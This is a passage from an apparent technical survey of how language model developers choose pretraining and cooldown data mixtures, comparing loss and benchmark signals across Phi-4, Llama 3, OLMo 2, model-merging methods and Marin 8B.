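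HumanEval has only 164 problems, which makes it a weak basis for a decision. A difference of 6.1 points is ten problems, and 1.2 points is two. For models that solve about 60% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is between 3.8 and 5.4 points, so even the largest HumanEval gap could easily be chance. HumanEval also adds an error of 0.5 to 0.7 points to the eight-test average, nearly as much as the synthetic-heavy mixture's lead. Leaving it out would raise that lead to 1.8 points. The differences on TriviaQA are more trustworthy because it has thousands of questions, although each mixture still had only one run.

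### From 1 trillion tokens to 10 trillion

Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens with the following shares:

| Source | Share | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

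The epochs can be calculated from the other columns. For synthetic text, 40% of 10 trillion tokens is 4 trillion, which divided by 290 billion gives 13.8. Synthetic text, web pages and rewrites add up to 70% here, compared with 75% in the design of the test runs.

At 1 trillion tokens, a 40% share of synthetic text is 400 billion tokens, or only 1.4 epochs. The test runs therefore could not show what happens when a model reads the same text almost 14 times, unless the team shrank its sources in proportion, which Abdin and colleagues don't mention. They write that short runs rank mixtures much as long runs do, but only up to the point where a model begins to overfit a repeated source. Their evidence that 14 epochs is below that point comes from the experiment with 12 epochs and from the web-free models, whose scores kept improving for more than 20 epochs.

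The Phi-4 Technical Report also describes a high rank correlation between models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, provided that the mixtures are different enough. It gives no figure for either correlation. The need for different mixtures is a limitation because, at the end of a search, a developer usually has to choose between similar ones.

Factual knowledge held up in the full run. The pretrained Phi-4 scored 0.7 points below the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 on TriviaQA, while it gained 8.9 points on MATH and 10.3 on MMLU-Pro. The finished model also outscored much larger ones on mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after the team had collected all its training data, so the gains in mathematics were not just memorised test questions. Overriding the average may have done very little harm, since Abdin and colleagues observed that post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained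 model into an assistant, largely closed the gap to the synthetic-heavy mixtures. They suggest optimising the pretraining mixture for scores after post-training, which they had not done.

### How much code

The published test runs kept the share of code fixed, so they provide no evidence for the 20% in the final mixture. In the same period, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at Cohere (2025) ran a controlled comparison of code shares in *To Code, or Not to Code?*. They trained six models of 470 million parameters for 200 billion tokens each, with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% code. The rest of the data was ordinary text with code and programming forums removed. They too report benchmark scores but no validation loss, and their prompts contained no solved examples.

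Average accuracy on 11 tests of reasoning and reading was highest with 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model. It stayed high up to 75% code, then fell, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the text-only one. On two tests of factual knowledge, scores fell by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Programming scores rose linearly with the share of code. A developer looking only at the reasoning tests could have picked almost any share from 25 to 75%, and only the knowledge tests would have ruled out the upper end. Factual recall limits the share of code here, much as it limited the share of synthetic text in Phi-4.

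These percentages are relative changes, so some look larger than they are. A text-only model that trained for twice as long scored 49.0% on reasoning and 9.5% on knowledge. Measured against those scores, the gain in reasoning at 25% code would be about 1.7 points, and the loss in knowledge would be about 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much in a single run.

The kind of code also mattered. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of a code-only model's training text with synthetic Python problems they had checked for correctness, its programming score rose by 45% and its reasoning score by 9%.

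They also tested code in the cooldown, using 40 billion tokens of high-quality text. A cooldown with 20% code raised one model's reasoning score from 53.0 to 54.9 and its knowledge score from 9.9 to 10.9. Without code, the cooldown improved knowledge by only about 0.3 points and didn't improve reasoning. More interestingly, the cooldown with code changed the order of four recipes for the preceding 400 billion tokens. The scores below are averages of reasoning and knowledge.

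| Recipe before the cooldown | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| Half code throughout | 30.0 | 32.1 |
| Half code, then 90% text | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Code only, then 90% text | 31.4 | 31.2 |

After the cooldown, the text-only recipe moved from last place to second, and the recipe that began with pure code moved from second to last. Only three of the six pairs of recipes kept their order, which is no better than guessing. The differences after the cooldown are small, so some of the reversals may be noise. Still, most of the benefit of early code for these tests disappeared once every model had received some code at the end. A developer who compared the recipes just before the cooldown would have badly overestimated the difference between the first and the third. For programming itself, the text-only recipe remained the worst, scoring 4.4% against 8.4% for the recipe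 with half code throughout.

### Rewritten text judged by bits per byte

A study from October 2026 approaches the share of synthetic text from the side of loss. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, mixed FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with rewritten versions of its pages. The rewriter was SmolLM2, a model of 1.7 billion parameters, which had turned the pages into mathematics lessons, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. They trained about 600 models with shares of rewritten text from 0 to 100% and fitted the formula

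L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the share of rewrites. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The last is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ · ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ · ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

Here λₙ measures how much of the held-out text resembles the natural pages more than the rewrites, and λₛ how much resembles the rewrites more. The constants ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well each kind of training text covers the part that the other covers better. If both are close to zero, the share that minimises E(R) is simply

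R = λₛ / (λₙ + λₛ)

The best share of rewrites then equals the share of held-out text that looks like rewrites. For Paloma, whose 16 sources Roberts and colleagues weighted equally, the fitted constants give a best share of 0.32.

They also charged each mixture for the compute spent on rewriting, 4 × (rewriter's parameters) × R × D operations. This penalises rewrites heavily when the trained model is small, so the best share rises with the budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². At that largest budget, the recommendation depended strongly on the measure:

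- By bits per byte on Paloma, the best share was 32%.
- By bits per byte on the correct answers to ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, it was 75%.
- By accuracy on the same three benchmarks, it was 64%.
- By bits per byte on reference solutions to mathematics and programming problems, it was 100%.

The estimated best share of rewrites varied just as much among Paloma's own sources. On C4 and Wikipedia, it was zero throughout the range of the smaller runs, while on programming languages it approached 89%. So a developer who used ordinary web text as the target, as RegMix does, might have added no rewrites.

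Roberts and colleagues then trained four models of 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each and recorded both signals, which the Phi-4 team did not do:

| Share of rewrites | Bits per byte, Paloma | Bits per byte, correct answers | Accuracy on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 0.731 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.700 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.698 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.719 | 59.4% |

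Loss clearly favours adding some rewrites. Accuracy hardly changes between 0 and 50% rewrites, so a developer who saw only accuracy could not have chosen among the first three models. The estimate of 64% is also uncertain, because it comes from a formula fitted to weaker models and accuracy is almost flat near its peak. Loss and accuracy rank the two extremes in opposite order. The model trained only on rewrites has lower loss on both Paloma and the correct answers than the model trained only on natural pages, but its accuracy is 2.5 points lower.

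The two measures also disagree on MMLU, though by less. Raising the share of rewrites from zero to 50% lowered the bits per byte of the correct answers from 0.850 to 0.809, but accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.4%. This may be because the rewrites, many of them lists of questions and answers, mostly taught the model the form of an answer, though Roberts and colleagues did not test this.

The recommendation of 100% for mathematics and code needs even more caution. FineWeb-Edu contains little of either, and the only alternative was a rewrite of the same pages. A developer would normally add real code, as Microsoft did. The code measure is also the probability the model assigns to a reference solution, which doesn't show whether the programs it writes would run. The formula also extrapolated poorly for code. The model trained at the predicted optimum had a loss 32% above the forecast, compared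 with an error of about 1% for Paloma.

Benchmarks can also favour less synthetic text than Paloma does. In a second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens. They pretrained the rewriter on those tokens, then fine-tuned it on 7 million tokens of sample rewrites by another model, GLM-5.2. With a compute budget equal to three passes over the data, a 3-billion-parameter model had the lowest Paloma loss with 13% rewrites, but it assigned the highest probability to the correct answers on the three question sets with no rewrites. SmolLM2 had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, so its rewrites probably added knowledge that the original pages lacked, while the new rewriter had almost nothing to add.

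The best share of rewrites depends as much on the natural text as on the rewriter. Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered web collection, and their models reached a lower loss on it. The best share of rewrites by Paloma loss then fell to about 8%, even without counting the resources needed for rewriting. Phi-4's 55% therefore can't be checked against any of these percentages. Microsoft had different web pages, much more varied synthetic text and a separate supply of code, so it would have had to run a new loss-guided search on those sources.

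## Testing data in short cooldowns, from Llama 3 to model merging

Training on Microsoft's five test mixtures for Phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as training the final model. A developer can test data with much less compute by training one model most of the way and then finishing copies of it on different data. The copies can already do some mathematics and programming, so a few billion tokens of new text may be enough to change their benchmark scores.

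### Changing the mixture for the last part of a run

In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) studied this approach at Databricks by training 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. They needed that many tokens to get a usable signal from MMLU. A model trained on half as many scored 24.7%, about the same as guessing, while the model trained on all 1 trillion scored 35.7%.

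For most of the run, about 71% of the text came from web pages, 22% from code and 7% from specialised sources such as Wikipedia. For the last 200 billion tokens, the researchers dropped a large, lightly filtered web collection and raised code and the specialised sources to 35% each. Better-filtered web pages made up the other 30%. They picked these shares by judgement, then varied how long the new mixture lasted:

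| Share of training on the new mixture | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Language understanding | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.7 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 61.5 | 35.4 |
| 5% | 40.2 | 17.0 | 18.5 | 61.1 | 37.6 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 60.4 | 38.5 |
| 20% | 42.6 | 23.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 | 39.3 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 60.4 | 38.9 |

Mathematics and programming kept improving up to 30%, but MMLU peaked at 10% and the overall average at 20%. Blakeney and colleagues therefore recommend 10 to 20% as a compromise between the targeted skills and general language modelling, both of which they measured with benchmarks, not validation loss. The average changes by less than a point between 10% and 30%, with only one run per length.

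The new mixture changed the amount of each kind of text as well as its timing. With a 20% final phase, the model trained on 127 billion tokens of specialised text instead of 72 billion, so some of the gain on GSM8K may come from the extra text. The total amount of code rose by only 12%, yet the HumanEval score improved by six points. That looks like an effect of timing, although six points is only about ten problems. The researchers did not test the same totals spread evenly over all of training, and they accept that some fixed mixture might do as well. They argue for the late change because searching for such a mixture would take many full runs.

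Blakeney and colleagues also used the final phase to measure the value of mathematical text. They repeated the 10% run without the mathematical sources, keeping the shares of the broader groups the same. GSM8K fell from 20.5% to 11.4% and MMLU from 43.2% to 29.7%, both below the scores of the model whose mixture never changed. They conclude that the mathematical text gave the model most of its mathematical knowledge and reasoning. But reading comprehension also fell, from 43.4% to 26.5%, and missing mathematics can't easily explain that. Perhaps those sources contained many questions with answers, and the model learned from them how to respond to a test. One run without the sources isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

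### One new source at a time

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta made the final phase of training into a routine test for small datasets. The team took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowered its learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the default mixture. Each test takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute for the 405-billion-parameter flagship. Meta found this more efficient than fitting scaling laws for every small dataset, but it published no results for individual datasets.

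Meta used scaling laws to choose the main mixture. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model would perform. To forecast benchmark scores, the team first predicted the log-likelihood of the correct answers from the amount of compute, then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Meta also trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and checked its benchmark scores. The final mixture had about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

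In a separate experiment, Meta added the training problems of GSM8K and MATH to the cooldown. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. According to Meta, the larger model was already good at reasoning and at learning from examples in its prompt, so it didn't need practice on similar problems. Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the actual cooldown data so that few-shot scores would still measure how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks.

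Walsh and colleagues on the OLMo 2 team ran even smaller tests, which they call microannealing. For each test, they started from the finished 7-billion-parameter pretraining checkpoint, mixed a mathematical source with a roughly equal amount of web text, and trained on the whole mix while lowering the learning rate to zero. The 19 tests used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full midtraining runs of 50 billion tokens each. The team judged the results on MMLU and a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, and kept the other 1,119 GSM8K questions for the final evaluation.

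| Mathematical text in the test | Its share | Total tokens | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | – | – | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Small collection | 35% | 0.6 billion | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Small collection, more web text | 12% | 1.7 billion | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Small collection, two copies | 51% | 0.8 billion | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| Small collection, four copies | 51% | 1.6 billion | 60.5 | 65.0 |
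| TinyGSM, solutions in code | 52% | 3.2 billion | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| TinyGSM, rewritten as prose | 48% | 6.4 billion | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| TinyGSM as prose, two copies | 49% | 12.6 billion | 62.1 | 70.0 |

TinyGSM is a set of 11 million synthetic school math problems with solutions in Python. Training on it in that form did not improve the score on the GSM8K sample. After another language model rewrote the solutions as ordinary explanations, training on them raised the score by 37 points over the starting checkpoint. Noise can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and the team found it with fewer than 10 billion tokens of training.

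On 200 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the scores for one, two and four copies of the small collection are too close to tell apart. Walsh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that some repetition helps. The MMLU scores are hard to compare with the starting checkpoint's because that checkpoint had not gone through a cooldown. When the team ran a 50-billion-token cooldown on the original pretraining mixture, MMLU rose from 59.8 to 61.8, while the GSM8K sample went from 28.5 to 27.0. The starting checkpoint is therefore a fair baseline for mathematics, but the MMLU gains in the table may come entirely from the falling learning rate.

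The tests shaped the midtraining mixture. Rewritten TinyGSM supplied 6.5 of the 10.7 billion tokens in the final mathematical collection, and Walsh and colleagues left out the version with code solutions. Unlike Meta, they included GSM8K's training problems and copies with changed numbers. After midtraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 24.1% to 67.5%, partly because it had trained on very similar questions. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 62.9%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, which the team did not use during development, rose by 3.6 points. Marin's developers also ran short cooldown tests, and the developers of Beam, another language model, tested their midtraining data.

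### Where in the decay the text arrives

The learning rate may explain Meta's result for the 405-billion-parameter model better than reasoning ability does. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured how well a finished model retains text from each part of its training. They computed the finished model's loss on each training batch, in the order it was trained on them. All the batches were random draws from the same mixture, so on average any difference in loss comes from when the model trained on them. The plot of these losses is the training re-evaluation curve, and its low points mark the text that the model retained best.

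To test whether a low point is also the best place for special text, the researchers trained models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. For each of three learning rate schedules, they did ten runs, each with 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of training. Under every schedule, validation loss on code-rich text was lowest when that text was placed where the curve was lowest. One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code-rich text was before that cut, even though ordinary training loss fell steadily after it.

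The explanation depends on the optimizer. Most developers use AdamW, which also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, a practice called weight decay. The final parameters are then a weighted sum of all the updates, and update i has the weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) · (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) · … · (1 − η_Tλ)

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ the strength of the weight decay and T the number of steps. The first factor is small for text that arrives when the learning rate is low. The other factors shrink the contribution of text that arrives early, because many later steps follow it. The largest weight therefore falls somewhere in between. If the learning rate declines in a straight line from η₀ to zero, and one ignores the warm-up, the weight is largest at the fraction

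1 − √τ, with τ = 1/(η₀λT)

of the way through training. For τ = 0.1 that is 68% of the way, and for τ = 0.02 it is 86%. Bergsma and colleagues add a factor that grows over training, because early updates also lose value as the rest of the model changes. This moves the best place later, but never to the last step, where the learning rate is zero.

Meta lowered the learning rate of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero over the last 40 million tokens of training. With 16 million tokens per batch, that is about three tiny updates. Bergsma and colleagues argue that the model could hardly have learned anything from GSM8K problems in so short a window. They assume that Meta tested the problems in that same window. If it did, the experiment is weak evidence about whether large models benefit from such text, and checking Meta's explanation would require a longer cooldown.

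They also tried the idea on a model of 3.9 billion parameters that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on 18 billion more, including 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics placed either halfway through or at the end. Placing them halfway gave a slightly lower loss on held-out mathematical web pages at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest learning rate, both placements left the model worse than before the extra training. All of these experiments used validation loss as the measure of success, and whether benchmark scores peak at the same point in training is an open question. A developer who tests a source over a whole cooldown also can't expect the same benefit from adding it in the last few steps of the real run.

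### From single sources to ratios

A test of one source can show that it is useful, but not what happens when it is combined with others. In OLMo 2's longer tests, the model scored 28.5 on the GSM8K sample after 50 billion tokens of filtered web pages, reference works and code. It scored 46.0 with a similar mixture that included instruction-style text, and 52.0 with one that included mathematics. With both, it scored 46.5, though it would have scored about 70 if the two gains had added up. The comparison is imperfect because only the first mixture had a large share of code, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 23 points. Instruction-style text and mathematics probably taught the model some of the same things, such as how to lay out an answer.

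The short tests also did not determine how much mathematics to use. In them, a 12% share did about as well as a 35% share. Mathematics made up 20.8% of the final 50-billion-token mixture because the team used its whole collection once. In a 300-billion-token version for the larger models, four passes through the collection made up only 10.8%.

The direct way to find a ratio is to run the cooldown several times with different shares. Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) did this for German in *KletterMix*, named after the 725-billion-token corpus they made by translating ClimbMix, an English pretraining corpus. They trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, taken after its main training stage, for about 12 billion tokens each, with German making up 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the data and ClimbMix the rest. They tested each copy on four benchmarks in German and the same four in English,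 with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Share of German text | Average German score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45.4 |
| 5% | 47.9 |
| 10% | 48.5 |
| 15% | 48.9 |
| 20% | 49.9 |

More than half of the improvement came from the first 5%, or 600 million tokens. The English average was 66.3 without German and 66.6 with 20% German, so the German text did no visible harm. The largest share tested scored best, so the best ratio may well be higher. The score differences between neighbouring shares are too small to trust, because there was only one run per share and one of the German benchmarks has only 100 questions. In the same researchers' experiments with smaller models, the average over these four tests had a standard error of about 1.3 points.

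Kraus and colleagues also report that training loss was lower on KletterMix than on two other German corpora. This is weak evidence of quality, because each model's training loss comes from its own corpus, and translated text may be easier to predict. Their benchmark comparison is more useful. They took a small model trained on one of the other corpora and continued its training on either KletterMix or the third corpus. Its average score was 39.4 with KletterMix and 37.6 with the third corpus.

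### Averaging models instead of training on mixtures

Five runs were enough to vary one ratio between two corpora. With four or seven sources, a developer would need far more. Two methods from 2026 replace most of those runs with arithmetic on the parameters of a few models. Model averaging was already common: the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, for example, is an average of three midtraining runs that used the same mixture in different orders. DeMix, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, propose, and MergeMix, from Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, average models trained on different data to imitate a model trained on a mixture:

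1. Train a base model on general text.
2. Make one copy per domain and continue training each copy on its own domain.
3. Choose a candidate mixture, such as 60% mathematics and 40% code, and average the copies' parameters in those proportions. If a parameter is 1.10 in the mathematics model and 0.95 in the code model, it becomes 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 1.04.
4. Score the merged model on benchmarks.
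5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for dozens of mixtures, fit a regression from shares to scores, as in RegMix, and use it to search for the best mixture.
6. Train the real model on that mixture.

Only steps 1, 2 and 6 involve training. Belenki and colleagues had also trained one model per source, but they averaged the models' predictions to estimate loss, which requires running every model on each token. A merged model is a single network that can write solutions and programs, so both new methods use benchmark scores as their target. Neither paper checks whether selecting by validation loss would have led to the same mixtures.

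Li and colleagues used models of 1.7 billion parameters and seven datasets: one general, three mathematical and three of code. They mixed each dataset half and half with general text before training the domain models. To test whether merged models rank mixtures correctly, they trained a reference model on each of 96 real mixtures for 50 billion tokens. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the proxies' scores and the reference models' scores, averaged over general, code and mathematics benchmarks.

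| Proxy models | Training tokens | All mixtures | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 trained on 2 billion tokens each | 224 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 trained on 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 112 merged from seven models trained on 30 billion tokens each | 211 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Merging was about as accurate as the longer proxy runs and used less than a sixth of the tokens. The last column matters more to a developer, who has to choose among good mixtures, but the average there combines very different results. Among the best quarter of mixtures, merging's correlation was 0.97 for mathematics, 0.80 for code and 0.00 for the general benchmarks. The longer proxy runs reached only 0.03 on the general benchmarks, perhaps because the good mixtures hardly differ on them.

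The mixture that Li and colleagues obtained from 224 merged models had an average rank of 24 against the 96 reference models. The best mixtures from RegMix and from CLIMB, a similar search that proceeds in rounds, averaged about 28, although those searches used twice as many training tokens. (Li and colleagues gave RegMix larger proxies than the original and made it predict benchmark scores instead of loss.) The advantage held when they trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. However, the search had clearly not settled on one best mixture, because the recipe depended heavily on how many merged models they scored. With 56, 112, 224 and 448 merged models, the search gave the general dataset a weight of 2%, 27%, 22% and 45%, and the average mathematics score of the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 12.0 to 19.3.

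Wang and colleagues tested their version on midtraining, using an 8-billion-parameter model that activates 1.4 billion parameters per token. Their four domains were mathematics, code, instruction-style text, and web pages with other sources. They trained each domain model on 5 billion tokens, scored 40 merged models, and then trained the real model on the chosen mixture for 200 billion tokens. To check the predicted order, they ran full midtraining on 12 other mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.92 for the overall score, and ranged from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge. With only 12 mixtures, a rough 95% interval for the overall correlation is 0.73 to 0.98.

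The resulting model averaged 58.4 over a large set of benchmarks. The best mixture that the company's data team found by hand averaged 57.9, and one chosen by a regression fitted to the team's ten full runs averaged 58.1. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that one mixture is better, but the manual search used 2 trillion tokens, while the domain models used 20 billion, a hundredth as many. Scoring the merged models added comparatively little compute. The mixture found by merging also beat the manual one on a model of 16 billion parameters.

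### Where the average goes wrong

Wang and colleagues compare the two procedures mathematically, for plain gradient descent over a short stretch of training. To a first approximation they agree exactly: each domain pushes the parameters in its own direction, in proportion to its share. The difference comes from curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the parameters move. For two domains with shares s and 1 − s, their error term simplifies to

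trained − merged ≈ −½(ηT)² · s(1 − s) · (H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

where η is the learning rate, T the number of steps, and g and H the gradient and curvature of each domain's loss at the starting point. The error is zero when one domain has the whole mixture and tends to be largest near an even split. It also quadruples when training lasts twice as long. In a merged model, the mathematics never affects how the model learns code, so merging leaves out part of the very interaction that tests of single sources miss.

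Li and colleagues measured the consequences with one mathematical dataset and one of code. They compared merged models with models trained on the actual mixtures, using 30 billion tokens in each case:

| Mathematics / code | Code score, trained | Code score, merged | Mathematics score, trained | Mathematics score, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 30.9 | 30.1 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| 40% / 60% | 31.5 | 23.1 | 15.1 | 11.2 |
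| 60% / 40% | 29.5 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| 80% / 20% | 25.1 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In real training, halving the share of code from 80% to 40% lowered the code score by only 1.4 points, but the merged models predicted a drop of 10.5 points. A developer who averaged the merged models' two scores would pick the mixture with 80% code, which has the lowest average of the four in real training. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging ranks instead of scores. In this example, that would leave the four merged models tied, which is less misleading but doesn't help the developer choose. Wang and colleagues average normalised scores, so their method depends more on the domain models staying close to the base.

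Shorter training keeps the models close but weakens the correlation with the reference models. In this experiment, the merged scores were within 4% of the real ones on average after 2 billion tokens per model. After 30 billion, they were 18% too low for mathematics and 25% too low for code. But in the main experiment with seven datasets, the correlation was only 0.55 when the domain models had trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with 0.81 at 30 billion. Presumably the briefly trained models hadn't yet learned enough for good and bad mixtures to score differently on the benchmarks. The correlation also fell, from 0.79 to 0.65, when the domain models' training data contained no general text. Li and colleagues fixed it at half of every dataset, so their search can't find a mixture with less than 50% general text.

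Neither group tested its domain models at the end of a full cooldown. Li and colleagues stopped lowering the learning rate at 20% of its peak. Wang and colleagues kept it constant, even in their full midtraining runs, where they averaged checkpoints to imitate a cooldown. They measured their correlation of 0.92 with this procedure, so the mixtures could rank differently in a run that lowers the learning rate to zero.

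## Marin 8B and the split between loss and few-shot scores

Marin is an open project that publishes its code, data and experiment reports. While training an 8-billion-parameter model on 12.7 trillion tokens in 2025, it tracked both benchmark scores and validation loss, unlike the studies of model merging. The two measures repeatedly conflicted in the final phase of training. Few studies of this phase record both. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), for example, measured only validation loss and left benchmark scores to future work.

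The Marin team writes openly about its mistakes, but it changed its plans as it went, so many of its comparisons lack a proper control. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, it trained on 93% web pages from DCLM, 6% code and 1% mathematical text. It tracked the loss on a large part of Paloma, especially the English web pages of C4.

### Short cooldown tests

Before the first full cooldown, Marin ran short cooldown tests like those of the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 teams, replacing about 30% of the pretraining mixture with a candidate source. Text that developers usually call high-quality, such as arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, lowered the loss on similar held-out text. But benchmark scores did not improve over a control run on the unchanged mixture. In its conclusions, the team makes the stronger claim that general task performance got worse.

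The team then added FLAN, Google's large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers, to all the tests. With 70% pretraining text, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text, most runs improved on both loss and scores, and this split did best of those the team tried. Without the high-quality text, a mixture of 70% pretraining text and 30% FLAN scored below the control.

The Marin team believes that the broad web contains many multiple-choice questions and similar text, which teach a model to use the solved examples in a prompt, while papers and encyclopedia articles contain few. Replacing web pages with papers would then remove some of this text, and adding FLAN would restore it, though FLAN may teach little beyond the format of a test. This doesn't explain why FLAN alone did worse than no change, since that mixture had the most task-like text. Perhaps 30% was too much of a repetitive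 source.

The retrospective describes these outcomes without scores. Marin's run report *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing* gives more detail on a related set of tests. The team took a checkpoint from about 2.8 trillion tokens into training and cooled down six copies on different data, for 50 billion tokens each. One copy stayed on DCLM alone. The others also received FLAN, web pages selected for relevance to the science subjects in MMLU, or the same kind of pages rewritten as questions and answers.

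The control copy, which stayed on DCLM, had the lowest loss on C4, but the two mixtures with rewritten pages scored about two points higher on the science questions. A developer who chose by C4 loss would have kept the old data. The lead is modest, though, and each mixture was run only once.

These tests also come closest to checking the explanation about format. A longer run with 40 billion tokens of the original science pages did about as well as a run with 15 billion tokens of rewritten pages. So the question-and-answer form seems to have made each token more useful, although the runs differed in total length and the rewriting may have changed more than the form.

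FLAN looked worse here than in the earlier tests. It gave the lowest loss on Paloma overall and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, but mixtures with FLAN did worse on average on the science questions than those without it. Whether FLAN helps seems to depend on which benchmarks a developer cares about. FLAN also took up space in the mixture that more science text could have filled.

Benchmark scores can also rise because the training data contains test questions. In Marin's *Medical Data Anneal*, the team suspected that one source had improved the MMLU score this way. The source had an overlap score of 0.195 with MMLU, against 0.01 or less for two other medical sources, so the team decided to repeat the experiment without it.

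Other short tests, reported in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, found no major improvement over the control for versions of Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange in Markdown, a simple text format that preserves headings and tables. The team used all three in its final cooldown anyway, partly because it hoped that Markdown would make the model more useful in applications. In Marin's *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, the team concedes that its earlier tests had not carefully controlled for the effect of changing the data mid-run. It planned to judge the next candidates by loss on Paloma, loss on instruction data and accuracy on MMLU.

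### The two full cooldowns

For the first full cooldown, the Marin team switched to DCLM HQ, a more strictly filtered selection of web pages, and added papers, mathematics and reference works. They left out FLAN because they distrusted its repetitive templates. They also left out synthetic mathematics, a decision they later called a mistake. Loss on C4 rose substantially during this cooldown. Yet the finished model scored 65.3% on MMLU with five solved examples, compared with 63.9% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 66.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

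Marin then had more computing time than expected, so it raised the learning rate again, trained for about 6 trillion tokens, mostly on Nemotron-CC (another large web collection), and ran a second cooldown. This time the loss on C4 fell a lot.

| | First cooldown | Second cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 trillion tokens | 1.34 trillion tokens |
| Main web source | DCLM HQ, 68% | Nemotron-CC, 70% |
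| FLAN | none | 3% |
| Final learning rate | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Loss on C4 | rose | fell |
| MMLU, five examples | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| GSM8K, eight examples | 50.9 | 61.3 |

The scores in the last column reflect a short extra stretch of training at the final learning rate. C4 loss is not a reliable guide, even though loss and scores both improved in the second cooldown. Someone watching C4 loss during the first cooldown would have concluded that the new data were damaging the model, which later beat OLMo 2 on MMLU.

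However, the first cooldown does not show that the new data raised the MMLU score, because Marin reports no MMLU score from the start of the cooldown and did not run a full cooldown on the old mixture for comparison. The second cooldown does not isolate the effect of the data either, because it followed trillions of tokens of further training and changed the data, the final learning rate and the batch size at once. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes the same problem with a cooldown that changed the learning rate, the data and the context length together.

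The Marin team suspects that C4 is formatted differently from DCLM HQ and more like Nemotron-CC, but did not test this. At the same high learning rate, the loss on C4 was already considerably lower during training on Nemotron-CC than it had been on DCLM. This suggests that the data mattered apart from the learning-rate decay, though the model had also trained for longer by then. The subject matter may have mattered as well, because a strict quality filter could remove much of the everyday writing that C4 contains.

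The team also briefly continued training the cooled model at its low final learning rate, adding the synthetic mathematics and FLAN data that the team had left out. GSM8K rose from 50.9% to 61.1%, but MMLU barely changed, going from 65.3% to 65.1%. FLAN had seemed essential in the short tests but did not improve MMLU here. Those tests added FLAN while the learning rate was still high, which may explain the difference.

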